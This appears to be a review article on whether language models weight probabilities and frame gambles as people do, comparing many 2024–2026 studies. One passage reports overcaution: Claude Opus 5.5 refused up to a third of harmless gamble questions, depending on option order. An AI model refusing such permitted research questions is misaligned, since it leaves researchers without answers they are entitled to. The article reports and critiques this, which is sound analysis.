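Six of the questions concern preferences. The table gives the percentage of each large model's answers that matched the human pattern.

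| Human pattern | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe with gains but gamble with losses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Refuse an even bet to win $110 or lose $100 | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Gamble on a tiny chance of a gain but pay to avoid a tiny chance of a loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive five minutes to save $5 on a $15 item but not on a $125 item | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
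| Prefer an urn with known odds to one with unknown odds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but wait the extra day if both are a month away | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

Across the families, the newer large models were 23 percentage points less likely than their predecessors to answer preference questions rationally, and 27 points more likely to answer them as people do. On the ten questions about beliefs, however, the newer models were 41 points more likely to be rational and 33 points less likely to make the human mistake. Bini and colleagues found that large models differed from smaller ones in similar ways, though the 22-point rise in human-like preferences was not statistically significant. The trend in preferences also rests on only six questions, one of which concerns patience instead of risk.

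Two other tasks used charts, which only six of the models could read. When the models saw 1,000 stock price charts and decided how much to invest, the large ones responded more than the small ones to visually striking returns, as people do. When the models forecast a random series, the large ones predicted the next value well, while the small ones overestimated how much past movements would persist. The large models made the same mistake when forecasting five steps ahead, so their beliefs were not always rational.

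The trend toward human-like preferences didn't extend to probability weighting. In the first part of the question in the table's third row, the model chooses between a 0.001 chance of $5,000 and a sure $5. In the second part, it chooses between a 0.001 chance of losing $5,000 and a sure loss of $5. The two options in each part have the same expected value. Most people take the gamble in the first part and the sure loss in the second, as overweighting of small chances predicts. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the first gamble is worth about $41 and the second is as bad as a sure loss of about $22, although a chance of 0.001 is far outside the range where they trusted their formula.

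None of the 400 answers from the four large models showed this pattern. The rational pair for a risk-averse chooser is the sure amount in both parts, which GPT-4 chose 92% of the time and Llama 3 70B 28%. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro never gave either the human or the rational pair, so they must have either gambled in both parts or taken the sure $5 and gambled on the loss. Prospect theory's value function produces the second combination when there is no probability weighting, but the published percentages don't distinguish the two combinations.

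### One model, several curves

Different studies of the same model find substantially different probability weighting curves, which suggests that the model doesn't have a stable one.

Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo did not distort probabilities for gains, but Jia and colleagues found that it gave a 10% chance a weight of only 0.07. Ross and colleagues offered sure amounts and printed the expected value, while Jia and colleagues offered two risky options and forbade any explanation. Jia and colleagues also repeated their lists after telling each model to imagine a person of a given age, sex, education, marital status and place of residence. GPT-4 Turbo's weighting parameter then fell from 1.18 to 0.85, which means it went from underweighting small chances to overweighting them. Gemini 1.0 Pro changed in the opposite direction, with its parameter rising from 0.88 to 1.22.

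Qwen2.5-32B had a gamma of 1.001 for gains when estimated from the certainty equivalents that Corazzini and colleagues collected, and 0.867 when estimated from the choice frequencies of Wang and colleagues. Corazzini and colleagues ran a compressed version of the model, which may account for some of the gap. The difference in method is at least as likely a cause, since any inconsistency in the model's choices also affects the second estimate.

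Claude 3 Opus allows a harder test, because the parameters from one study can predict the answers in another. The values that Jia and colleagues fitted predict that the model will value a 0.001 chance of $5,000 at about $9 and take it over a sure $5. They also predict that it will accept a sure loss of $5 to avoid a 0.001 chance of losing $5,000. People typically give this pair of answers, but Bini and colleagues never got it from the model in 100 attempts. However, the curve was fitted on chances of 10% to 90% and may not hold at 0.1%.

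People's gammas also vary between studies, but they are nearly always below 1, so researchers can start by assuming the typical human curve for a new group of people. Language models have no such default. The newest models with a fitted curve, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, had gammas of 2.888 and 0.814 on the same questions. Finding out how a particular model weights a 1% chance requires measuring it on that model, with the prompt and kind of gamble it will actually be given.

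## Does step-by-step reasoning remove the distortion?

Step-by-step reasoning mostly removes the distortion in ordinary gambles with stated odds. Reasoning models choose by expected value far more consistently than conversational models, and OpenAI's 2026 models come close to choosing this way even with extended reasoning switched off. But nearly all of this evidence comes from chances of 10% or more, much of it from coin flips, and people distort chances of 1% or less the most.

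### Three pairs of gambles

Ge and colleagues gave 360 American adults and 20 models the same three pairs of gambles. Fourteen of the models were finished, and the other six were intermediate versions from the open Olmo 3 family, saved at different stages of training. Each pair appeared once with gains and once with losses. The table covers the gain versions. Its last column is a prediction from Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters.

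| Option A | Option B | Expected values | Higher expected value | Predicted human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 | A | A |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 | B | A |

When the amounts are losses, every entry in the last two columns flips.

Each model answered every version of a question ten times, with the options in both orders and three answer formats. Ge and colleagues also showed the gambles as lists of past payoffs, and their main comparison includes both kinds of question. They recorded how often each chooser picked a given option, then correlated these rates between choosers. A correlation of 1 means two choosers' preferences rise and fall together from question to question, and 0 means they are unrelated.

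The three frontier reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with a hypothetical chooser that always takes the option with the higher expected value. The four conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all had correlations below 0.5 with it. Correlations between models were always above 0.8 within a group and typically about 0.6 or below across groups. Neither group chose much like people. The highest correlation between a frontier model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the reasoning models were further from people than the conversational ones.

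People's own correlation with the maximizer was only 0.14. Ge and colleagues attribute this to their questions, which they modeled on classic ones where people depart from expected value. The table supports this explanation. The predicted human choice goes against expected value in four of the six questions and agrees with it only on the first pair, where the options' expected values differ by 36 cents. Someone who always followed those predictions would have a correlation of −0.33 with the maximizer. The low figure therefore doesn't show that people nearly ignore expected value. Adding a few easy questions, such as an 80% chance of $100 against a sure $5, would have raised it considerably without any change in people's preferences.

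### What the fitted gammas are worth

Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the choices, and the results seem to contradict the correlations. The three reasoning models have gammas of 0.81, 0.81 and 0.84 for stated odds, compared with 0.79 for people. Taken literally, these values mean that reasoning models overweight small chances about as much as people do.

The questions can't support that reading, because very different parameters predict the same six choices. A chooser with GPT-5.1's gamma of 0.81 and utility exponent of 0.87 picks the higher expected value every time. So does a chooser with the values for the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think, a gamma of 1.16 and an exponent of 1.33, and so does one with no distortion at all. The three would value a 1% chance of $100 differently, at $1.34, $1.81 and $1 respectively, but the smallest chance in the experiment was 10%.

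The confidence intervals show the same problem. GPT-5.1's interval for gamma is 1.14 to 1.22, which excludes the model's estimate. The human interval is 0.01 to 2.21, so 0.79 is a weak benchmark for people too. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the parameters as precise.

Reasoning and conversational models do differ clearly in how sharply their choices respond to a difference in value. The parameter for this, which has a ceiling of 1,000, was between 711 and 1,000 for the reasoning models and between 27 and 244 for three of the four conversational ones. The fourth, GPT-4.1, chose almost at random between losses and was the only frontier model with a fitted gamma above 1 (2.17). Most of the conversational models therefore failed to choose the option with the higher expected value because they were inconsistent, for example changing their answer when the options swapped places. Reasoning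 removed a lot of noise in this experiment, but we can't tell from it whether reasoning also removed a distortion of small chances.

Asking conversational models to explain their choices was a poor substitute for reasoning. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most of them closer to the maximizer, but asking for a brief mathematical explanation often moved them away again. The prompt asked for a letter plus an explanation, so a model could choose A or B first and justify it afterwards. Ge and colleagues didn't test whether explaining before choosing works better.

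### A nearly straight curve

Tak and colleagues came closer to measuring the weighting curve. They first tested whether models obey the four rules behind expected utility. A chooser must be able to rank any two options and must not rank options in a circle. Some mix of a better and a worse option must be as good as an option in between. Mixing the same third gamble into both options, with the same probability, must not reverse a preference. Across several model families, models that wrote out their thinking before answering obeyed these rules more often than models that didn't.

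Tak and colleagues considered models without thinking too inconsistent for a meaningful fit. Their main analysis therefore uses a reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They offered it sure amounts against gambles with a stated chance of a gain and fitted a two-parameter version of the formula that Jia and colleagues used,

w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^a),

which returns p itself when a and b are both 1. The fitted curve was close to that straight line, and the utility exponent was about 1. The model switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value overtook the sure amount. It also showed little loss aversion.

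This method has its own ambiguity. If utility is x^r, the certainty equivalent of a chance p of winning G is

G × exp(−(b/r)(−ln p)^a),

so b and r matter only through their ratio. When a is 1, a chooser with b and r both at 1.3 underweights every chance and overvalues large prizes, and the two habits cancel exactly. We can say that Qwen3-4B priced gambles close to their expected value, but not that its weights and its utility were each undistorted.

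The result is still better evidence of a straight curve than Ge and colleagues' gammas, because it was estimated from certainty equivalents instead of six choices. But it comes from one small model, and the main analysis has no matching curve for the same model with thinking switched off. The curve also stopped being straight when a prompt told the model to feel fear, which led it to give even high chances a low weight.

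Other departures from expected value remained when the model reasoned step by step. Given two options with the same expected value, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred known 50% odds to unknown odds, as people do. It would also sell an object for less than it would pay to buy it, the reverse of the usual human pattern.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

Models' choices were becoming more consistent before reasoning models existed. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) covers OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. With each generation, the model's choices followed its fitted values more closely. People were about as consistent as GPT-4.

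*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, ending with GPT-5.6. Each model chose between a 50% chance of 20 points ("Tokens" in the prompt) and a sure amount of 5 to 15 points, in whole steps, and answered every question 50 times. The average certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 points for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

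The gamble's expected value is 10, but an estimate of 9.49 counts as risk neutral on this ladder. A risk-neutral chooser prefers the gamble to a sure 9, prefers a sure 11 to the gamble, and is indifferent at 10. If it takes the sure amount at 10, it switches between 9 and 10, and the estimate is about 9.5. Language models tend to break ties this way. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most of the nine models took the gamble in only 11% to 38% of trials with equal expected values, although GPT-4o mini took it in 57%.

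The smaller OpenAI models approached neutrality less directly. Nano, the smallest, was more cautious in GPT-5.4 (7.06) than in the oldest generation tested (8.97), and mini rose from 7.23 in GPT-4 to 10.02 in GPT-4.1. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a point of neutrality.

All fifteen models ran with their built-in reasoning mode off, although half of the prompts asked for an explanation before the answer. GPT-5.6 was therefore risk neutral without using its reasoning mode. By contrast, Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their non-reasoning models were risk averse, to varying degrees, when choosing between portfolios.

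Mikaelson and colleagues also ran the 50% gamble on four leading 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, at each developer's default reasoning setting. They asked the question in dozens of forms that shouldn't matter to a chooser with settled preferences. The first three models' answers hardly changed. Their certainty equivalents did not change when the order of the options was swapped, or when the eleven sure amounts were shown together instead of one at a time. The same two changes shifted Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.95 and 1.46 points.

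The benchmark calls these numbers "stability" scores, but they measure variation, so a higher score means a less stable model. When the same prompt was repeated, Opus 5 scored 0.312 and no other model scored above 0.034. Opus 5 was therefore the least stable of the four, although one sentence in the paper calls it "substantially more stable" than the others.

### Do newer models calculate the answer?

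Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are stable because they calculate the expected value and act on it. A calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded, so this would explain why neutrality and stability appeared together.

Their first piece of evidence comes from the older OpenAI models. These were closer to risk neutral when they were shown all the sure amounts at once instead of one at a time, and when they explained their reasoning before answering instead of giving only an answer. Both changes make it easier to compare the options by calculation. The result for explanations is more convincing, because a model shown the full list would also look risk neutral if it simply switched halfway down. The sure amounts ran from 5 to 15, with the expected value exactly in the middle.

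The second piece of evidence comes from what the models wrote. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, mostly on realistic scenarios such as choosing a crop or an investment. Two other language models, which weren't told which model had written each answer, classified all 13,538 answers that went against expected value and a sample of those that followed it. The newer model went against expected value less often in every family except Zhipu AI's GLM.

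These answers change the hypothesis somewhat, because the older models could do the arithmetic too. Most models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of the answers that went against it, and the figure was rarely wrong. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 (62%), GPT-4o (52%) and Llama 3.3 (31%). Several older models calculated the expected value and then chose against it because of the scenario. Newer models more often ignored the scenario. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This suggests that the main change is in how models use the calculation.

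The models' written explanations fit their choices well, although, as Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge, such explanations are an imperfect guide to how a model reached its choice. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro each departed noticeably from their behavior on bare numbers in only one of 21 varied situations, a scenario about investing a pension fund.

### Claude Opus 5 and 5.5

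Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is the clearest exception to the trend. It was strongly risk averse in six of the thirteen realistic scenarios. In the pension scenario, a teachers' fund chooses between a certain annual return and an even chance of 12% or 2%. Opus 5 wrote that the gamble averages 7% but still chose a certain 6%. Its stated reason was that a shortfall would hurt retirees who had little capacity to absorb it, while a surplus would do them only limited good.

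Opus 5 treated the 50% chance as 50% but valued the outcomes unequally, which expected utility allows, so this isn't probability weighting. More reasoning can take a model further from expected value if the model uses it to think about who bears the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk averse in this scenario, but not in the others.

Opus 5 departed furthest from its baseline in scenarios about an AI's own position. In one, an AI can choose between a guarantee of making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the guarantee, and its stated reason was that it shouldn't treat its own autonomy as something to maximize.

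Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the analysis. It refused up to a third of the calls for some gambles presented without a story, while Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 calls. In the autonomy scenario, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the guarantee did. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest in one part of the paper that the refusals are a reaction to particular wordings, and this seems more likely than their description elsewhere of a more extreme form of risk aversion. A refusal isn't a choice of the safe option, and a preference for safety shouldn't depend on which option comes first.

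### When there is nothing to calculate

Expected value is easy to calculate only when the odds are stated. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks without stated odds: flying a drone in uncertain wind, triaging patients and allocating investments. Each participant first reported how risky the situation seemed and then chose an action, so the experiment could separate misjudging a risk from tolerating it. Five of the six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, ranked in the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

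Models that would probably agree about a coin flip can still differ consistently in less clear-cut situations. Their answers to lottery questions also seem to be a poor guide to their choices in those situations, and more reasoning doesn't help. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, a model's lottery score predicted its choices in written dilemmas under almost no combination of prompt and reasoning level. The relationship seemed to turn slightly negative as models reasoned for longer, though most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

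### Would a 2026 model treat a 1% chance correctly?

Every gamble in Mikaelson and colleagues' benchmark had even odds, which they list as a limitation. This limitation is serious for the question of probability weighting, because Tversky and Kahneman's formula can produce the same choices as GPT-5.6. Under that formula, a chooser with linear utility and a gamma of 0.685, the human value that Wang and colleagues used as a benchmark, gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.452 and values Mikaelson and colleagues' gamble at 9.04 points. Like GPT-5.6, it therefore chooses the gamble over a sure 9 points, but a sure 10 points over the gamble.

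With linear utility, any gamma from about 0.68 to 1.47 produces the same switching point. Across that range, the weight on a 1% chance falls from about 4% to about 0.1%. A model could therefore get a perfect neutrality score on this benchmark and still value a 1% chance of $100 at anywhere from about 12 cents to about $4.

If newer models calculate expected values, they should handle a 1% chance as well as a 50% one, since the multiplication is no harder. The hypothesis that they calculate is the best reason to expect this, but it is inferred from coin flips.

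Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did test a gamble with tiny chances. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, they asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss and doubles with each additional toss. The chance of the first heads coming on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is $2ⁿ, so every possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, which is infinite. People nevertheless offer only small amounts, and so did most of the models. The median bid was $10 or $20, depending on the temperature setting, and only two or three of the 28 models failed to give a finite bid.

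In a second version, the game stopped after 20 tosses, which made its expected value $21. At the higher temperature, 26 of the 28 models bid exactly $21, and at the lower one, 25 did. More than half of that value comes from prizes that each have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance, so overweighting small chances should clearly raise the bids. Under prospect theory with linear utility and a gamma of 0.8, the game would be worth about $100, so the bids of $21 show no sign of this distortion.

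But the $21 is hard to accept as a measure of what the models value. The original game can't be worth less than the shortened one, because it pays at least as much on every sequence of tosses and more on some, yet many of the same models bid less for it. They probably report the expected value when it is finite and fall back on a conventional small bid when it is infinite. If so, the $21 shows that models can do a well-known calculation, but we learn little about how they would treat a longshot at a price someone else has set.

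A more direct test would vary the sure amount in the question Bini and colleagues put to older models, a choice between a 0.001 chance of $5,000 and a sure $5. A model that calculates expected value should switch to the sure amount at about $5, while one that weights small chances as people do should keep choosing the gamble until the sure amount is several times larger. Mikaelson and colleagues recommend studying such gambles next, because very small chances of extreme payoffs or disasters matter most for safety.

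## Does the wording of a gamble change the choice?

The wording of a gamble often changes a model's choice, even when the expected values stay the same. A model may choose differently when the prompt lists past payoffs instead of odds, uses words instead of numbers, or describes a border dispute instead of a sum of money. Wording affects reasoning models less than conversational ones, but mainly when one option has a higher expected value.

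When rewording a gamble changes a model's answer, the change is evidence of a human-like bias only if the new wording adds no information and shifts the model's choices in the same direction as people's. If the wording does add information, the new answer may be a correct response to it. Changes with no consistent direction mean the model's choices are unstable. Most of the experiments are consistent with at least two of these explanations.

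### Past payoffs instead of odds

People overweight rare outcomes when they read the odds of a gamble, but they tend to choose as if they underweight them when they learn the odds by trying the options. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap. Small samples partly explain the gap, since someone who tries an option five times has a 59% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time.

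Ge and colleagues tested a simpler version by listing 20 or 100 random draws from each option, so the reader had nothing to remember. With these lists, every frontier model chose more like people and less like the expected-value maximizer. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and large for the conversational models. People's choices moved towards the maximizer.

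The shift in human choices may be due more to the questions than to people. In one pair, the expected values are only 36 cents apart. If a program draws 20 payoffs from each option independently, the two averages will typically differ by about $12, so a near tie becomes a question with a clearly better answer for someone who goes by the list. The comparison is fair only if the maximizer also goes by the list. It probably does, because otherwise GPT-5.1's choices could hardly have stayed so close to the maximizer's.

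Much of the change in the conversational models' choices was noise. The fitted parameter for how sharply choices respond to differences in value fell from 181 to 11 for DeepSeek-Chat's gains and from 221 to about 5 for Claude Haiku 4.5's, but only from 1,000 to 460 for GPT-5.1's. Small reasoning models also became noisier. Qwen2.5-Math-7B chose almost perfectly by expected value when it had the odds, but erratically when it had to work them out from a list. The length of the list was not the obstacle, since many models came closer to maximizing expected value with 100 payoffs than with 20.

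### A hundred choices in a row

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) describes an experiment closer to real experience. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people chose between the same two options 100 times without knowing the odds. After every round, they saw what both options had paid. The models received their history either as a running conversation or as a full summary in each prompt, and had to reply with a single letter.

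In two of the four tasks, the safe option always paid 0 and the risky one had a rare, large outcome. The table shows how often each player took the risky option. The last column gives this rate for a rule that picks whichever option paid more in the previous round.

| Risky option | Expected value | People | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Copying the last winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of +1, 10% chance of −10 | −0.1 | 71% | 82–90% | 74–85% | 90% |
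| 90% chance of −1, 10% chance of +10 | +0.1 | 28% | 33–49% | 14–16% | 10% |

People and models both chose as if the rare outcome mattered too little, and their average choices were similar. But their choices changed differently from round to round. Models reacted strongly in the round after a rare outcome and hardly at all in the round after that. People's sensitivity to the outcome was lowest three rounds later, then grew for about ten rounds, as if they thought another one was becoming due.

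People also switched options more often after a surprising outcome, even when it should have confirmed their choice, but no model did this. People who had taken the safe option switched to the risky one 58% of the time after seeing that it had just lost 10, compared with 48% after seeing that it had gained 1.

Copying the last winner accounted for 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and the form of the history, and 67% of people's. But when GPT-4o mini received the history as a conversation, 92% of its choices in the second task fit a different rule, which is to switch after any payoff that isn't positive. Since the safe option pays 0 and the risky one usually loses 1, this rule alternates between them most of the time, so the model's 49% rate of risky choices in that task doesn't show a preference for the jackpot.

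These models were small and cheap and answered with one letter, so the result may not extend to stronger ones. Li and colleagues gave their five models the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws repeatedly from four decks of cards. Two decks pay more per card but lose money in the long run because of their penalties. The models avoided those decks more successfully than people did and learned to do so faster. The test is famous, so a model may know from its training data which decks are good, which it couldn't have known about Horowitz and Plonsky's unnamed options.

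### What does "very unlikely" mean to a model?

People describe most real risks in words rather than numbers. Wang and colleagues measured how seven models interpret 14 phrases for likelihood by offering a choice between a stated chance of winning $100 and, for example, being "very unlikely" to win $100. The stated chance rose from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points. If a model picks the stated chance less than half the time at 15% and more than half the time at 25%, it treats the phrase as equal to a chance between 15% and 25%. Wang and colleagues estimated the exact chance by linear interpolation.

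| Phrase | People | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 88% | 83% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Likely | 80% | 42% | 5% | 65% | 50% | 46% |
| Possible | 60% | 36% | 5% | 55% | 4% | 4% |
| Unlikely | 25% | 33% | 20% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Very unlikely | 10% | 31% | 18% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The human figures come from an earlier experiment. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several human studies and gives similar values, about 12% for "very unlikely" and 20% for "unlikely".

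Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' values broadly agree with people's, but the table supports this only for the strongest phrases. The entries of 3% don't show that a model takes "very unlikely" to mean 3%. The lowest chance on offer was 5%, so a model that always preferred that chance to the phrase gets a value of about 2.5%, however it interprets the phrase.

The middle rows are stranger. Qwen2.5-7B chooses a 5% chance of winning over a "likely" win, although it treats "unlikely" as worth a 20% chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses a 5% chance over a "possible" win. A better explanation for many of the low values than misunderstanding is that models avoid vague odds. Bini and colleagues' large models always chose an urn with known odds over one with unknown odds, and a choice between a number and a word measures that preference along with the meaning of the word. It's implausible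 that either model misunderstands these words so badly. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models translated such phrases into numbers much as people do, though they gave higher numbers when they believed the statement attached to the phrase.

Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in their original gambles with phrases and refitted prospect theory for the five open models. The table shows gamma and whether each fit passes their two tests.

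| Model | Gamma, numbers only | Gamma, words in the safer option | Gamma, words in the riskier option | Gamma, words in both | Fit passes with numbers / with words in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.54 | 1.41 | 1.33 | Yes / Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.02 | 1.48 | No / Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.46 | 1.74 | No / Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.66 | Yes / No |
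| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.65 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.99 | Yes / No |

Only Mistral-7B has an acceptable fit both when the gambles are in numbers and when they are entirely in words. Its weight on a 10% chance falls from 0.19 with numbers to 0.05 with words, so it overweights small chances in the first case but appears to neglect them in the second. In three of the five models, gamma rises sharply when the riskier option is in words, as we would expect if they discount vague chances. In Qwen2.5-32B, gamma falls.

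The substitution was also rough. Wang and colleagues looked for pairs of phrases whose values, scaled to add up to 100%, came close to the original odds. For Qwen2.5-32B, they replaced 10% with "somewhat likely" and 90% with "almost certain". The model's own values for these phrases scale to 32% and 68%, so the second experiment offered it a different gamble. The wording was incoherent too, because a player can't be almost certain to win $5 and somewhat likely to win $1,700 instead. The study had no human comparison group, and people might well have been confused by the same questions.

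### Gains, losses and stories

A 1998 meta-analysis, cited in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), found that describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses reliably changes people's choices, and that the size of the effect depends on the task's design. Ge and colleagues report that their conversational models were very sensitive to this framing, but their reasoning models were not. They also report that people, surprisingly, were closer to the reasoning models.

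The surprising result comes from the scoring, which gave full marks to a chooser that reversed its choices exactly between the gain and loss versions, for example by picking option A 80% of the time with gains and 20% with losses. An expected-value maximizer, someone who follows prospect theory and someone who tosses a coin would all get full marks. The high human score therefore doesn't show that people ignored the difference between gains and losses. The conversational models' low scores show that they failed to reverse their choices when they should have, and a habit of picking the first option would be enough to cause that.

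*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) provides cleaner evidence of a bias. Seven models gave advice on high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as a gain or as a loss, as when a doctor cites a 90% chance of success or a 10% chance of failure. The advice moved between yes, uncertain and no in 32% of 6,644 matched groups. In 92% of those cases, it went from yes to uncertain or from uncertain to no when the wording changed from gain to loss, whereas random variation would have gone both ways. Direct reversals were rare, at 0.63%. This is a bias because the two wordings carry the same information, but it differs from the risk seeking that prospect theory predicts for losses, since the models became warier of an option when its bad side was mentioned.

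*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) put gambles into stories. Five models played a chief executive, a jobseeker, a coach or a head of state and chose among a sure gain of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, which all have the same expected value. Each story had one version about seizing an opportunity and another about preventing a loss, and each model answered each version 25 times. Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2 from safest to riskiest and subtracted the average for the gain version from the average for the loss version. A positive difference means more risk taking under threat, as prospect theory predicts, and the maximum is 2.

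| Scenario | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.64 | +1.80 | +1.68 | +1.84 | +1.40 |
| Career change | −0.48 | −0.56 | −0.60 | −0.37 | −0.52 |
| Business merger | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.24 | −0.20 | +0.12 |
| Naval crisis | +0.28 | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Border dispute | +0.27 | +0.64 | +0.56 | +0.43 | +0.24 |
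| Border dispute, in French | +0.13 | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Trade route | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.36 |

The championship game had by far the largest effects, and the reversed effect in the career story was larger on average than the effect in any military story. These results contradict Payne's abstract, which describes the military effects as far larger than the civilian ones. The two English-language military confrontations, the naval crisis and the border dispute, produced a positive effect in all five models, but three of those ten effects were not statistically significant. The models chose the most aggressive option only once in about 720 answers to the English geopolitical stories.

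The championship result is better explained by a sensible reading of the story than by loss aversion. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left, so a guaranteed half-point lead wins the title, while the all-out attack works only a quarter of the time. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind and playing safe guarantees defeat. GPT-4o justified the attack as the only realistic chance of a comeback. A good coach would probably also play safe in the first case and attack in the second, because a coach cares about winning, not average points.

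The career story can be read the same way. A person whose industry is laying off staff has good reason to take a guaranteed job, and the models took it in 87% of answers to that version, compared with 42% when the story was about growth. Even in the border dispute, one version is about recovering occupied territory and the other is about expanding control, a difference many people would consider morally relevant.

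In a control experiment, Payne removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same three options in mathematical notation. The framing effect disappeared. Both models called the options equally good in nearly every answer, and when they had to pick one, they took the sure gain all 399 times. Payne concludes that the bias comes from the language of the scenarios. But the prompt also defined the value of an outcome as equal to its size and asked for the highest expected value, so a model that followed the instructions could not have shown a framing effect.

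The two thinking models in Payne's study were as sensitive to the stories as the other models, which seems to contradict Ge and colleagues. The results probably differ because Payne's options all had the same expected value. O3 calculated that value correctly in about 85% of its military answers, but because the options were tied, only the story was left as a basis for choosing.

### Fear, anger and feelings about money

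Human experiments often find that fear makes people choose more safely and anger makes them take more risks. Tak and colleagues tried to reproduce this in Qwen3-4B, both by telling the model in a prompt what it felt and by steering, which means adding a direction associated with an emotion to the model's internal activations while it runs.

The prompts had extreme effects. A model told to feel fear almost never gambled, however good the odds, and even mild fear stopped it from gambling altogether. Anger made it gamble when the sure amount was worth more. Steering had smaller and less reliable effects, but they looked more human. The model gradually became more cautious as the fear signal grew stronger, and it still responded to expected value. In people, sadness weakens the preference for known odds over unknown ones. Steering the model toward sadness also weakened this preference, while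 prompting it to feel sad strengthened it.

The prompted fear looks like acting. In a reasoning trace that Tak and colleagues use as an illustration, the model works out that the gamble is better, notes that the user wants it to show fear, and turns the gamble down. The model is following instructions, which explains why the effect is so hard to moderate. This also makes the fitted curves hard to interpret. A model that refuses every gamble has no point of indifference, so its refusals can't show whether it distorts probabilities or follows a rule against gambling. Tak and colleagues acknowledge this problem for loss aversion, where they had to draw a stand-in line for the model prompted to show fear. Extended reasoning made models more responsive to the emotion prompts.

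*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* tested whether models use feelings without being told to have any. Nine models rated how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50, and then chose between sure amounts and 50/50 gambles. When they rated each amount separately, the ratings grew much more slowly than the amounts. With a typical power-law exponent of 0.2, a £10 gain would be rated only 1.6 times as good as a £1 gain. Eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than losses of the same size, whereas people in the same task rate the two about equally. When two of the models rated all the amounts in one prompt, their ratings rose almost linearly with the amounts.

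Each model's own ratings generally predicted its choices no better than the amounts of money did. The one exception was Kimi K2.5 when it could see its earlier answers, and even then, prospect-theory curves fitted separately to each simulated participant predicted its choices at least as well as its ratings did. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and three other models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower one. Loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across the nine models, compared with 2.25 in Tversky and Kahneman's data.

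## Do language models commit the gambler's fallacy?

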